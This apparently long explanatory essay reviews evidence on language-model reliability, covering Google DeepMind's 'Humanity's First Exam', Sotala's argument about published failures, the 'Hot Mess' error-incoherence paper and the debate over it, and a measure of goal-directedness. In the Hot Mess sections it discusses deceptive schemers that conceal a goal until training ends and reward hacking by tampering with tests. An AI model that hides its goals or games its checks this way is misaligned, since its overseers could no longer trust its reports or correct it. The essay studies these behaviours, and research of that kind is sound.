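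Both kinds of model are right equally often on a single try. But a user can learn to avoid the questions that the second kind always gets wrong, while the first kind might get any question wrong.

These numbers are only illustrative, and the exam itself has a stricter rule. Its questions come in 136 families of four: a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four questions correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in total (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The models could not search the web or run code. Kelly and colleagues compare this strict score with a lenient one, which measures whether a model can solve a family at least once.

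OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with 97.8% on a single try and 92.4% of families under the strict rule. If its mistakes were independent and equally likely on every question, it would have got all 16 answers right in only about 70% of families (0.978<sup>16</sup>), so its mistakes must be concentrated in a small number of families. It still solved every family at least once. If nearly all its mistakes fell in the 7.6% of families where it lost credit, it got roughly three in ten answers wrong there.

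### How the team chose the questions

Kelly and colleagues used social media posts that showed new models making silly mistakes to choose which basic skills to test. They then wrote new questions for each skill. Each question had to be simple to explain, easy for people without special knowledge, and absurd for a strong model to get wrong. In May and June 2026, the team tried the seed questions four times each on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a question only if any model got it wrong at least once.

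The exam therefore doesn't measure how often models fail easy questions in general, because the team left out questions that the models consistently got right. But one wrong answer in 20 was enough to include a question. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, about 46% of questions would produce at least one mistake in 20 attempts. The older models may have nearly always answered some of the chosen questions correctly, so a newer model's success on them is not necessarily a sign of progress.

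People made mistakes too. According to Faisal, at least three of four human raters answered each seed question correctly, and the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. The five best models scored higher, even though the team had chosen questions that suited people and that a model had gotten wrong. The human figure covers only one attempt, so it doesn't show how people would do under the 16-answer rule.

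Other experiments suggest that people are fairly consistent, including in their mistakes. In *Accurate, yet inconsistent?* (2021), five annotators were highly consistent when the researchers altered the input, though they were less accurate than the models on several tasks. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) gave people the same everyday reasoning problems twice. Getting a problem wrong the first time raised the likelihood of getting it wrong again by a factor of 3.84, so inattention and guessing cannot explain all the errors. Changing one word in these problems caused similar mistakes in people and in 46 openly available language models.

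### Errors of perception

Mistakes in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that these included misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). Images appear in 316 of the 544 questions, or 58%, so questions with images accounted for a disproportionate share of the wrong answers.

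A model that miscounts coffee mugs in an image may be able to count but fail to detect one of the mugs. By contrast, a model that subtracts the small kiwis in a word problem or gives the usual answer to an altered riddle has all the information in plain text. Extra reasoning also helped far less on visual questions than on text, possibly because reasoning can't recover a detail that the model never picked up from the image.

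The exam is therefore better evidence that models are unreliable than that they recite from memory. Kelly and colleagues focus on where people can safely rely on these models, and draw no conclusion about the models' goals.

### Four kinds of improvement

Critics of the argument from brittleness reply that the failures shrink as models become more capable. Shrinking failures could mean higher accuracy, a smaller gap between familiar and changed versions of a task, greater consistency, or success on new problems. A model can improve in one of these ways without improving in the others.

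Accuracy has clearly risen, but a model can score higher on a standard test and still fail when the questions change slightly. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of earlier studies, describes this pattern in tests of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe or intend. A typical question asks what someone would expect to find in an unopened container with the wrong label. GPT-3 largely failed such tests. GPT-4o and o1-mini pass many of them, but small changes to the questions still disrupt their reasoning. Those models are now old, so the survey doesn't show whether the best current models have the same weakness.

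The evidence is mixed on whether the gap between familiar and changed versions of a task is smaller in newer models. The probability of the answer affected o1's decoding of ciphers as much as GPT-4's, but the drop in performance on famous puzzles with a trivial change shrank from GPT-4o to o1 and again to o3.

Whether a gap has shrunk can also depend on how we measure it. Suppose an old model scores 60% on a familiar task and 40% on a changed version, and a new model scores 98% and 93%. The gap has fallen from 20 points to 5. But the old model makes 1.5 times as many mistakes on the changed version as on the familiar one, and the new model makes 3.5 times as many. The new model is far more useful on both versions, yet the change accounts for a larger share of its mistakes on the changed version.

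Consistency has improved along with accuracy, and it's hard to separate the two. In *Humanity's First Exam*, the weakest model got credit for 18.6% of families under the strict rule, compared with 92.4% for Astra. Accuracy alone can explain much of a gap like this. If mistakes are independent, a model that is right 90% of the time will answer 16 questions in a row correctly about 19% of the time, and a model that is right 98% of the time will do so about 72% of the time. To show that a model has become more consistent as well as more accurate, researchers have to compare its score with the score its accuracy predicts. Astra's score is more than 20 points higher than that prediction.

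The lenient score hardly distinguishes between strong and weak models. Kelly and colleagues charted 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and all scored at least 98.5% on it. Under the strict rule, even the leading models differed widely in reliability. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 got credit for 73.7% of families, and Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, got credit for 80.5%.

Like the models in *Brittlebench*, those in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) varied in how consistently they answered paraphrased questions. On average, they gave the same answer to every paraphrase for about 70% to 85% of questions.

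### Sotala's argument about published failures

Models may also do better on known failures because developers have trained them on those cases. Kaj Sotala's *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (2025) collects simple tasks that the leading models of the time got wrong. Sotala argued that if later models succeeded on these tasks, this would be "zero evidence" that they could reach general intelligence.

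One task was a sliding puzzle with six named pieces and three empty squares on a three-by-three board. The models had to find the smallest number of moves from one arrangement to another. The answer is 15:

1. A piece can move one square at a time, up, down or sideways.
2. The six pieces start 2, 2, 2, 3, 3 and 3 squares from their targets, so any solution needs at least 15 moves.
3. A solution with exactly 15 moves exists, so it must be the shortest.

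Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave a solution in which pieces vanished and reappeared. GPT-4.5 used 30 moves and said this was the minimum. But when Sotala first asked how to solve such puzzles in general, Claude named a suitable algorithm. Sotala then gave it the puzzle, and it wrote and ran a program that found a 15-move solution.

Other failures came from everyday use. Claude kept asking several questions at once when coaching a user, despite being told to ask exactly one at a time. In a story, a character left an object in a jacket and hung the jacket in a closet, but Claude later had her touch the object in her pocket. Sotala accepted that a little training would fix any of these problems, but worried that the models needed it at all, given everything else they could do. The post concludes that language models probably need a new breakthrough before they can handle real novelty. It does not discuss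 whether they have goals.

Failure on a task can be strong evidence against general ability even when later success is no evidence for it, because developers can train on a task once it is published. Before publication, a model can succeed only if its abilities extend to the task. Afterwards, it may succeed even if its abilities would not have extended to the task without that training.

Bayes' rule shows how much this matters. Success favours general ability only to the extent that a general model is more likely to succeed than a narrow one. Take some invented numbers:

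1. A general model solves the task 95% of the time, and a narrow model solves it 10% of the time.
2. If nobody has trained on the task, success multiplies the odds that the model is general by 95/10, or 9.5.
3. If developers have certainly trained on it, the narrow model also succeeds 95% of the time. Success then multiplies the odds by 1, which leaves them unchanged.
4. If there is a 50% chance that developers have trained on it, the narrow model succeeds 52.5% of the time. Success multiplies the odds by about 1.8.

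Sotala says only that developers might fix a published failure, so a model's success on it is still weak evidence. It would be no evidence only if developers were certain to fix that failure.

A reader who commented on the post tried the sliding puzzle on OpenAI's o3, which solved it by writing a search program. OpenAI released o3 at about the same time as the post, so it could not have trained the model on that puzzle. Sotala's objection therefore doesn't apply here, though this is only one case. After discussion in the comments, Sotala also became less confident that reasoning models would leave the overall picture unchanged, lowering the probability from about 70% to at most 30%.

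### Results on fresh questions

*Humanity's First Exam* avoids part of this problem because the team wrote new questions and kept 432 of the 544 private. Developers could not have trained on the private questions, and the best models still answered almost all of the exam correctly on a single try. But developers could have trained on similar questions, since counting objects and following odd instructions are well-known weaknesses. The results show that the models can succeed on questions beyond published examples, but not that they can succeed on unfamiliar kinds of task.

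Google is also running a public competition to find more everyday questions that current models get wrong, and Rojas expects the winning entries to shape future versions of the exam. A test that keeps adding questions models get wrong will always contain failures, even if failures become much rarer among all the questions people ask.

Research mathematics is a harder test, because a model can't recite a proof that nobody has written. Sotala expected models to keep improving on benchmarks and on tasks whose answers can be checked automatically, but not to produce many novel results. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers written by a model it had not released. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. If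 each group corresponds to one problem, the model made progress on about 9% of the problems. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking.

That is a large number of novel results, so this part of Sotala's prediction was wrong. Results on other new problems are also evidence against it. In June 2026, the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second round of a test called First Proof (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet*). Kelly and colleagues begin their paper with AI's recent successes in mathematics, including computer-verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow.

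These results do not prove that the models reason as people do. Sotala quotes the writer Thane Ruthenis, who thinks that a language model retrieves the closest "template" problem it knows and fills in the details, while a person can build a new model of the problem from scratch. A model using templates might still find a new proof by combining familiar techniques. But Ruthenis also suggested that the template method might stop improving at around GPT-4's level, and newer models have gone far beyond that level, whatever method they use.

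Another reason the same generation of models can produce new theorems and still miscount coffee mugs is that success in mathematics does not require consistency. A mathematician needs only one correct proof and can discard the failed attempts, so a model that solves 9% of a set of hard problems is very useful. An assistant with the same success rate at reading road signs would be useless.

Even on unfamiliar tasks, a model's score can depend heavily on its harness, the software that feeds it information and carries out its actions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the organisers' harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's. The model can therefore do better with good support than the organisers' result suggests, but OpenAI's result doesn't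 show how it would manage without that support.

The mathematics results leave the other half of Sotala's prediction largely untested. Sotala expected progress to remain concentrated in areas where a computer can check the answers, and mathematics is one of them. It is harder to check how well a model coaches a person or keeps track of a jacket in a long story. But visual questions do not fit the prediction neatly, because answers to counting questions are easy to check and models still get some wrong.

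## Random errors and systematic errors

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele and colleagues ask whether models' errors look like the pursuit of a wrong goal. A model that coherently pursues the wrong goal should keep producing the same unwanted outcome, while a model with no consistent goal should fail differently from one try to the next. The researchers therefore measure how much of a model's error repeats and how much varies.

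### The survey behind the idea

The idea comes from *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, a blog post by one of the paper's co-authors, Sohl-Dickstein (2023). Sohl-Dickstein questioned the common assumption about superintelligent AI that machines will become more coherent as they become more intelligent, meaning that a single consistent set of goals will explain more of their behaviour. Humans are a counterexample, since they seem to be the smartest creatures but have conflicting goals and often sabotage themselves.

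Sohl-Dickstein tested this with a survey of 14 scientists. Some listed 60 entities: machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five then ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence, without knowing the hypothesis. Within each category, entities with higher intelligence rankings tended to have lower coherence rankings.

The rankers largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question in different ways. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and offers another explanation for the result. People may understand a crow's behavior less well than a sea anemone's, and mistake their own confusion for incoherence in the crow.

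Even if the pattern is real, it doesn't show that smarter machines would be safer. In a comment on the post, the writer Gwern points out that the argument also assumes that a powerful agent can harm a weaker one only if it is more coherent. That assumption is false, since people kill amoebas whenever they clean a sink, regardless of whether people or amoebas have the more consistent goals.

Sohl-Dickstein had already conceded part of this. An agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. In a made-up example, an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 80% of it coherently has an effective capability of 8. An agent with a capability of 100 that applies only 30% has an effective capability of 30, so it achieves more despite being less coherent.

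### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

Hägele and colleagues replaced the survey's opinions with a standard method from statistics. A kitchen scale that always reads 50 grams too high has a bias. A scale that reads 50 grams too high on some days and 50 grams too low on others is right on average, but its readings have a high variance. For a model, bias measures how far its average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from their own average. The two add up to the total error:

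Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

Error-incoherence = Variance / Error

It ranges from 0, when the model makes the same mistake every time, to 1, when its mistakes cancel out on average.

For a multiple-choice question, we can write the correct answer as 1 for the right option and 0 for each of the others, and do the same for the model's answer. The error on one try is the sum of the squared differences. Suppose the right option is A and the model picks A half the time and B half the time:

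1. A right answer has an error of 0. A wrong one has an error of 2, because it differs from the correct answer by 1 on two options. The average error is 1.
2. The model's average answer is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. It differs from the correct answer by 0.5 on both, so the squared bias is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5.
3. Every single answer also differs from the average answer by 0.5 on both options, so the variance is 0.5.
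4. Error-incoherence is 0.5 / 1 = 0.5.

The table adds three other invented models.

| The model's answers (A is right) | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| B, C and D, a third of the time each | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| A half the time, B half the time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A 90% of the time, B 10% | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

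The model that is right 90% of the time has the highest error-incoherence. Its few errors differ from its usual answer, so they count almost entirely as variance.

The same thing can happen when a newer model replaces an older one. Suppose the older model has an error of 0.40, of which 0.10 is variance. Its error-incoherence is 0.10 / 0.40 = 0.25. The newer model has an error of 0.02, of which 0.015 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.015 / 0.02 = 0.75. The newer model's error-incoherence is three times as high, although its answers vary much less.

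### The models and tasks

The team tested reasoning models from the summer of 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's openly available Qwen3 family. They collected at least 30 samples for each question or task because their estimates stabilized at about that number.

Two of the tests, the GPQA science questions and MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, were multiple-choice. The researchers used ten sets of worked examples for each question and ran each set three times. The variance therefore includes sensitivity to the prompt as well as randomness between identical tries. The commercial models gave a probability for each option instead of a single choice. The main results use a logarithmic version of the formula, but the squared version showed the same patterns.

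SWE-Bench is a set of 500 programming tasks in which a model edits existing software and automatic tests check the result. The researchers ran every task 30 times and recorded which tests passed. A test that fails in every run adds only to the bias, while one that fails in only some runs also adds to the variance.

The researchers also used questions about safety, such as whether a model would accept being turned off. Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers to one of these questions on almost every try. They chose that example because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it is not typical.

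For a more controlled test, they trained small transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to imitate an optimizer. The optimizer was a hand-written program that looked for the lowest point of a bowl-shaped mathematical surface. It started at random points and moved downhill in small steps of fixed length. The transformers, which had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters, learned to predict the program's next step. Each trained transformer then took 2,048 steps on its own from each of thousands of starting points.

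This experiment tests whether a network first learns the right target or first becomes good at reaching one. The transformers always produced their most probable output, so the variance came from the different starting points, not from repeated tries at the same problem.

### Longer reasoning and longer tasks

The most robust finding is that error-incoherence was higher when a model reasoned for longer or took more actions. This held for every task and every model. The small transformers' errors also became more incoherent with each step.

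Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question, splitting them into those with more reasoning than the median for that question and those with less. The two halves were about equally accurate, but error-incoherence was much higher in the half with more reasoning.

By contrast, telling a model to reason for longer improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence for every model except Claude Sonnet 4. Users do this by setting a larger reasoning budget, which controls roughly how much a model writes before it answers.

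### Larger models

The results for model size are mixed. The researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model they used, with 32 billion parameters, reasoned about them. Larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence on questions that needed little reasoning, but higher error-incoherence on those that needed the most.

The larger models made fewer errors on both easy and hard questions. Their bias shrank at about the same rate on both, but their variance shrank more slowly on the hard questions, where it made up a growing share of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar trend on the hardest MMLU questions, but Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

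In the optimizer experiment, bias also fell much faster than variance as the transformers got larger. Hägele and colleagues conclude that the networks learn the right target before they learn to reach it reliably.

### Averaging several answers

Averaging reduces variance but leaves bias unchanged. The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as expected from theory. For the older model in the example above, averaging ten answers would reduce the variance from 0.10 to 0.01. The squared bias would stay at 0.30, so the total error would fall only from 0.40 to 0.31, and error-incoherence from 0.25 to 0.03.

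Averaging out random errors over several runs is harder when a model takes actions in the world, because it usually can't undo an action and try again. If an agent deletes a database in one run, averaging that run with others won't restore the data.

### Accidents or misaligned goals

Hägele and colleagues illustrate the industrial accidents they expect by imagining an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted reading French poetry, and the plant melts down. Such an AI is dangerous even though it isn't trying to cause a meltdown.

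They also give a theoretical reason to expect such failures. Among all systems that change over time according to some rule, almost none steadily optimize a fixed target. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post by RobertM, answers that systems which write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them. In the discussion of the post, an author of the paper agreed and said that this was the point, because every interesting property takes work to train. But developers are working hard to train models to complete long, difficult tasks, so the rarity of optimizers among all possible systems gives little reason to expect this training to fail.

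### What the measure can show about goals

The main objection is that error-incoherence is weak evidence about whether a model pursues a goal. RobertM gives the example of a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its error-incoherence is over 99%, but it rarely fails, and RobertM sees no reason to conclude that it won't coherently pursue a harmful goal. By the same measure, a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything is perfectly coherent.

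The author replies that the nearly perfect model would still be the better one to have. If it did pursue a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies of the model and change over time.

RobertM objects that the paper assumes away deceptive schemers. The author replies that a schemer would count as a case of high bias, since it consistently achieves an outcome that its developers don't want. That is right once the schemer acts on its goal, but a test can count scheming as bias only if the model acts on that goal during the test. The agent on the grid that waits until training ends before it heads for corner B makes no systematic errors until then. Any mistakes it makes before that will be ordinary slips, and its error-incoherence may be high.

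One commenter on the post defended the paper with a better argument. A capable system with the wrong objective should identify the action that best serves that objective and take it every time. For example, an agent trained on a video game learned to run to the right instead of going for the coin, and it failed this way consistently. If the failures of capable models are mostly random, that is some evidence they don't combine great skill with a wrong objective. The commenter still calls this "extremely weak evidence" about whether much more capable AI will be confused or scheming.

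Another commenter objected that randomness can be part of a good strategy. The best way to play rock-paper-scissors against a strong opponent is to choose at random, and a player who does so is still trying to win. The objection doesn't affect the results on science questions or programming, where variation in the outcome means that some tries failed. But it makes the measure harder to apply to negotiation, conflict or any other task where unpredictability is useful.

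Hägele and colleagues called the measure "incoherence" in the original version of their paper, and their conference abstract still uses that term. One author conceded in the discussion that the term had confused readers, and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as more precise. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results imply for superintelligence. The team then revised the paper and its blog post to say "error-incoherence", and explained that the measure is separate from how often a model fails and from how consistent it is when it succeeds.

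### Repeated mistakes without a goal

RobertM also argues that the paper confuses inability with a wrong aim. The smallest transformers in the optimizer experiment had a large bias because they couldn't follow the path to the lowest point, not because they were heading for a different one. This distinction puzzled the author, because inability can itself cause a tendency to behave in a certain way.

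Brittle models can make systematic errors that are not evidence of a hidden goal. A model that adds every base-9 sum as if it were in base 10 makes the same kind of mistake every time. So does a model that always says two cars driving apart will meet after 2.3 hours. Both models' error-incoherence would be close to zero, but their mistakes come from applying a familiar method in the wrong place.

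Newer models repeat many of their mistakes. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested models that can process images, including GPT-5.4, on following a path through a picture and reporting a sequence of eight colours. Each model saw every picture three times. When two of a model's runs on the same picture both failed, their wrong sequences matched in 42% to 74% of cases, depending on the model. There are so many possible sequences that random guesses would almost never match.

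*MortarBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on mortgage applications, reports a similar result but draws too strong a conclusion from it. The researchers made two sets of documents for each question and found that an error on the first set made an error on the second more likely, by a factor of 3.0 for a Mistral model, 6.8 for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 for Google's Gemini. They conclude that the overwhelming majority of errors come from false beliefs, not random variation.

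But random errors can produce the same factor if some questions are harder than others. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of failing each version of the hardest tenth of the questions, and a 1% chance of failing each version of the rest:

1. It fails the first version of a question 5.9% of the time, and fails both versions 2.5% of the time.
2. After a failure on the first version, the chance of a second failure is 2.5 / 5.9, or about 43%.
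3. After a success on the first version, the chance of a failure on the second is 3.6%.
4. An error on the first version therefore makes an error on the second about 12 times as likely, even though every failure was a matter of chance.

It would be more informative to check whether the two wrong answers were the same, as *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* does.

Repeated errors also undermine averaging. According to *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026), when a model's most common answer is wrong, its other wrong samples often give that same answer instead of spreading over the alternatives. Taking more samples then only makes the wrong answer look more certain. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) examined about 23,000 sets of answers to reworded questions. In 5.2% of these sets, a model gave the same wrong answer at least 80% of the time. Different models shared some of these errors,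 so combining models did not reveal them either.

Consistency is still a useful sign of correctness on most questions. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), agents were right 82% to 87% of the time when they took much the same series of actions on each try, and 41% to 65% of the time when their actions varied a lot. The pattern reversed on hard questions. Agents behaved consistently in 61 cases, and 52 of those counted as wrong. The researchers defined hard questions as those that most models got wrong, so a high failure rate was expected, but the agents' behaviour in these cases showed no sign of uncertainty.

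This is consistent with Hägele and colleagues' finding that the random share of errors grows as tasks get longer, since they don't claim that all errors are random. But it weakens the link between systematic error and goals. A model that repeats a mistake may have misread a picture or applied the wrong rule, so the level of bias in a model's errors is poor evidence of whether it has a misaligned goal.

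### The dispute over model size

The paper's abstract emphasises that larger models are more incoherent "in several settings". RobertM calls this emphasis selective, because in most experiments error-incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. For Gemma 3, it fell in four of the five question groups and rose slightly in the hardest. RobertM thinks the upward trends for Qwen3 look like noise.

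The author instead points out that greater intelligence went with greater incoherence in two of three settings, the survey and the optimizer experiment, and that the relationship was mixed in the third. But only the third setting tested real language models. The survey collected opinions, and the transformers in the optimizer experiment had at most 5 million parameters. The author replies that trends in small systems often continue in much larger ones, which is how researchers came to expect large language models to work so well. That is a reason to repeat the experiment at a larger scale, but a trend found in transformers trained to imitate one optimizer may not carry over to models trained on text and then rewarded for completing tasks.

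The revised blog post describes the relationship between intelligence and error incoherence as inconsistent, which fits the data. The defensible claim is that making models larger does not reliably make their remaining errors more systematic.

Other evidence suggests that consistency lags behind accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) found that agents were only modestly consistent from run to run, and that the newest models did not reliably improve on both of its benchmarks. Reasoning models were generally more reliable, but their reliability had improved less than their accuracy. The paper measured how often outcomes varied, not what share of the error came from that variation.

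### Length or difficulty

One commenter on RobertM's post called the finding about length trivial, because models make more mistakes on harder tasks and there is no reason for misaligned goals to become more common at the same time. The objection assumes that mistakes are random. The repeated colour sequences show that they often aren't, so it was worth measuring whether the extra errors on long tasks would vary or repeat.

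It is harder to tell whether longer reasoning causes the variation. Comparing tries at the same question rules out the simplest alternative, that harder questions lead to both longer reasoning and more varied answers. But some questions may have one answer that a short argument can support and several that a long argument can support, so longer tries would end in more varied answers whatever model was answering. A model may also reason for longer on the tries where its first steps leave several answers open.

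*Value Leakage* (2026), a study of whether models' values bias their numerical estimates, shows how easily such a correlation can mislead. In Claude Opus 4.7, longer reasoning went with less bias on eight of nine questions, but it may not have caused the lower bias. When a model's first estimate fell on the "bad" side of a threshold, the model tended to reason for longer and make more estimates, so the first estimate could explain both the longer reasoning and the lower bias. The researchers argue that we have to change the amount of reasoning ourselves, for example with the effort setting, to find out what longer reasoning does.

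When Hägele and colleagues raised the reasoning budgets, error-incoherence mostly fell slightly. This is the best causal test in the paper, and its result is the opposite of what the correlation between longer reasoning and more incoherent errors would suggest. Larger budgets may also help models correct their mistakes, as the researchers suggest, so the result doesn't prove that extra reasoning is harmless. But it doesn't support the idea that reasoning for longer makes a model's errors more random.

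*The Hot Mess Paper Conflates Three Distinct Failure Modes*, another LessWrong post, proposes three other reasons that long tasks could produce varied errors. An agent may lose track of something it read early in a task, fail to look for information it needs, or have the wrong values for the situation. To separate these, experimenters could repeat the forgotten information just before the agent acts, then give the agent an explicit way to ask for more. Any harmful action the agent still took after both changes would come from wrong values. The post predicts that lost information explains most errors on long tasks and that wrong values explain few, but it reports no experiment. If the prediction is right, a model could behave erratically on a long task and still have a stable goal, which it would pursue more successfully if reminded of the information it had lost.

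### Badly chosen training goals

The paper's conclusion about accidents has an important exception, which its authors stress. They divide bias into the gap between what a model does and what its training rewarded, and the gap between what the training rewarded and what the developers wanted. For example, if developers want working software but reward a model whenever the automatic tests pass, a model that learns to tamper with the tests is doing exactly what the training rewarded.

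Greater capability should shrink the variance and the first part of the bias, but it does nothing to correct a badly chosen reward. Here is an example with invented numbers:

1. A weak model has a variance of 0.10. Its bias is 0.5, of which 0.3 is a failure to do what training rewarded and 0.2 comes from a badly chosen reward. The squared bias is 0.25, the total error is 0.35, and error-incoherence is about 0.29.
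2. In a much stronger model, the variance falls to 0.001 and the first part of the bias to 0.01. The second part stays at 0.2.
3. The stronger model's squared bias is 0.21², or about 0.044, so its total error is about 0.045 and its error-incoherence is only 0.02.

The stronger model makes far fewer errors, but nearly all the remaining ones are systematic. The researchers believe that their tasks had no meaningful gap between the reward and the intention, so their experiments do not show how often such a gap causes errors. They worry that this kind of bias would dominate wherever developers specify the training goal poorly, so they want more research on reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend.

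## Whether models use the abilities they have

A task score cannot show how hard a system is trying. A beginner at chess may think carefully about every move and still lose, while a grandmaster beats the same opponent while barely paying attention. Judging by results alone, we would conclude that the grandmaster cares more about winning. Error-incoherence has a similar weakness, because a model that lacks a skill may make random or repeated mistakes.

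*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) defines goal-directedness as the degree to which a system uses its abilities to achieve a given goal. On this definition, a weak model can be fully goal-directed even if a stronger one falls well short.

### The formula

The measure places a model's actual result between two others. One is the average result of choosing actions at random. The other is the best average result that a system with the model's own abilities could achieve:

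Goal-directedness = (Actual − Random) / (Full ability − Random)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of the available blocks:

1. Block heights range evenly from 5 to 10 cm, so the average block is 7.5 cm tall and a random two-block tower averages 15 cm.
2. If the model made full use of its ability to measure blocks, its towers would average 17 cm.
3. Its towers actually average 16.2 cm. It has gained 1.2 cm of a possible 2 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6.

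A second model might be worse at measuring, so that its towers would average only 16 cm even if it fully used its abilities. If its towers do average 16 cm, its goal-directedness is 1, even though they are shorter than the first model's.

A score of 0 means the model performs at chance, and a negative score means it does worse. A score above 1 suggests that the researchers underestimated the model's ability.

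### Building towers from blocks

Everitt and colleagues tested models in a simple text-based world with three, four or five blocks. There were four main tasks:

- **Information gathering.** The model builds the tallest possible two-block tower. It doesn't know the heights, but it can measure any block as often as it likes. Each reading is typically off by about 10%.
- **Cognitive effort.** The model knows the heights and has to divide all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. It only has to name the arrangement.
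- **Plan and execute.** The model also has to build the two towers, one action at a time. Each action has a 20% chance of turning into a random one, and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes interrupt the updates.
- **Combined task.** The model builds two equal towers but has to measure the blocks first.

Measuring repeatedly is tedious but effective. One reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 readings is typically off by only 0.2 cm.

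To find out what each model could do, the researchers tested the component skills separately. For the first task, they asked the model only to estimate the height of one block, and recorded its errors. Then they simulated a model that applies this skill in full:

1. Take the true heights of the blocks from one of the model's runs.
2. Add to each height an error drawn from the model's own record.
3. Pick the two blocks that now look tallest, and note how tall they really are together.

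The full-ability figure in the formula is the average over 10,000 simulations. For the other tasks, the researchers also measured how many arrangements a model could think of, how well it compared them and how reliably it could build a specified arrangement.

### What the models left unused

The team tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their shortfall was small enough to be due to chance.

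The most common failing was measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, but went ahead without them and built towers that were not the best possible.

A model's goal-directedness did not always match its performance. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers that the researchers specified, but no better than other models when they also had to plan the towers, so they got lower goal-directedness scores. On the same task, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash made mistakes but did about as well as their abilities allowed.

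The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Rankings were similar on two simpler tests of persistence, which measured how many readings a model took of a single block and whether it would rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests that goal-directedness is partly a general trait of a model, at least within this small world.

Persistence can be misleading, though. The weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and repeated the same action, which looks like determination if we only count actions. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that most models, given a choice of goals to work on, repeated their previous choice more often than people did. But most also favoured whichever goal came first in the list, so some of that apparent commitment may be habit.

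Encouragement had a modest effect. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its two-block towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed below the level its measuring ability allowed. *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly found that discouraging prompts reliably reduced effort and performance, while encouraging ones had mixed effects across models.

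### Whether the shortfall is really a lack of effort

A model might do worse on a larger task because the conversation is longer. To check this, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the component skills one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better than when they did the whole task on their own, so length was not the main cause. The researchers also read the logs and found that the models nearly always understood how to approach the tasks, although the prompt had to hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

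The full-ability figure is still uncertain, because a model may not make a full effort on the component skills either. In one published run, Gemini 1.5 Flash only had to estimate the height of a block and could take unlimited readings. It took three and submitted their average, which was 0.2 cm too low. More readings would probably have made the estimate more accurate.

This kind of error makes a model look more goal-directed than it is. In the worked example, if the researchers estimated the model's full-ability result at 16.5 cm when it is really 17 cm, they would calculate a goal-directedness of 1.2 / 1.5 = 0.8 instead of 0.6. The opposite error is also possible, because the simulation assumes that a model can combine its skills without loss. If it can't, the full-ability figure is too high and a lack of ability will look like a lack of effort.

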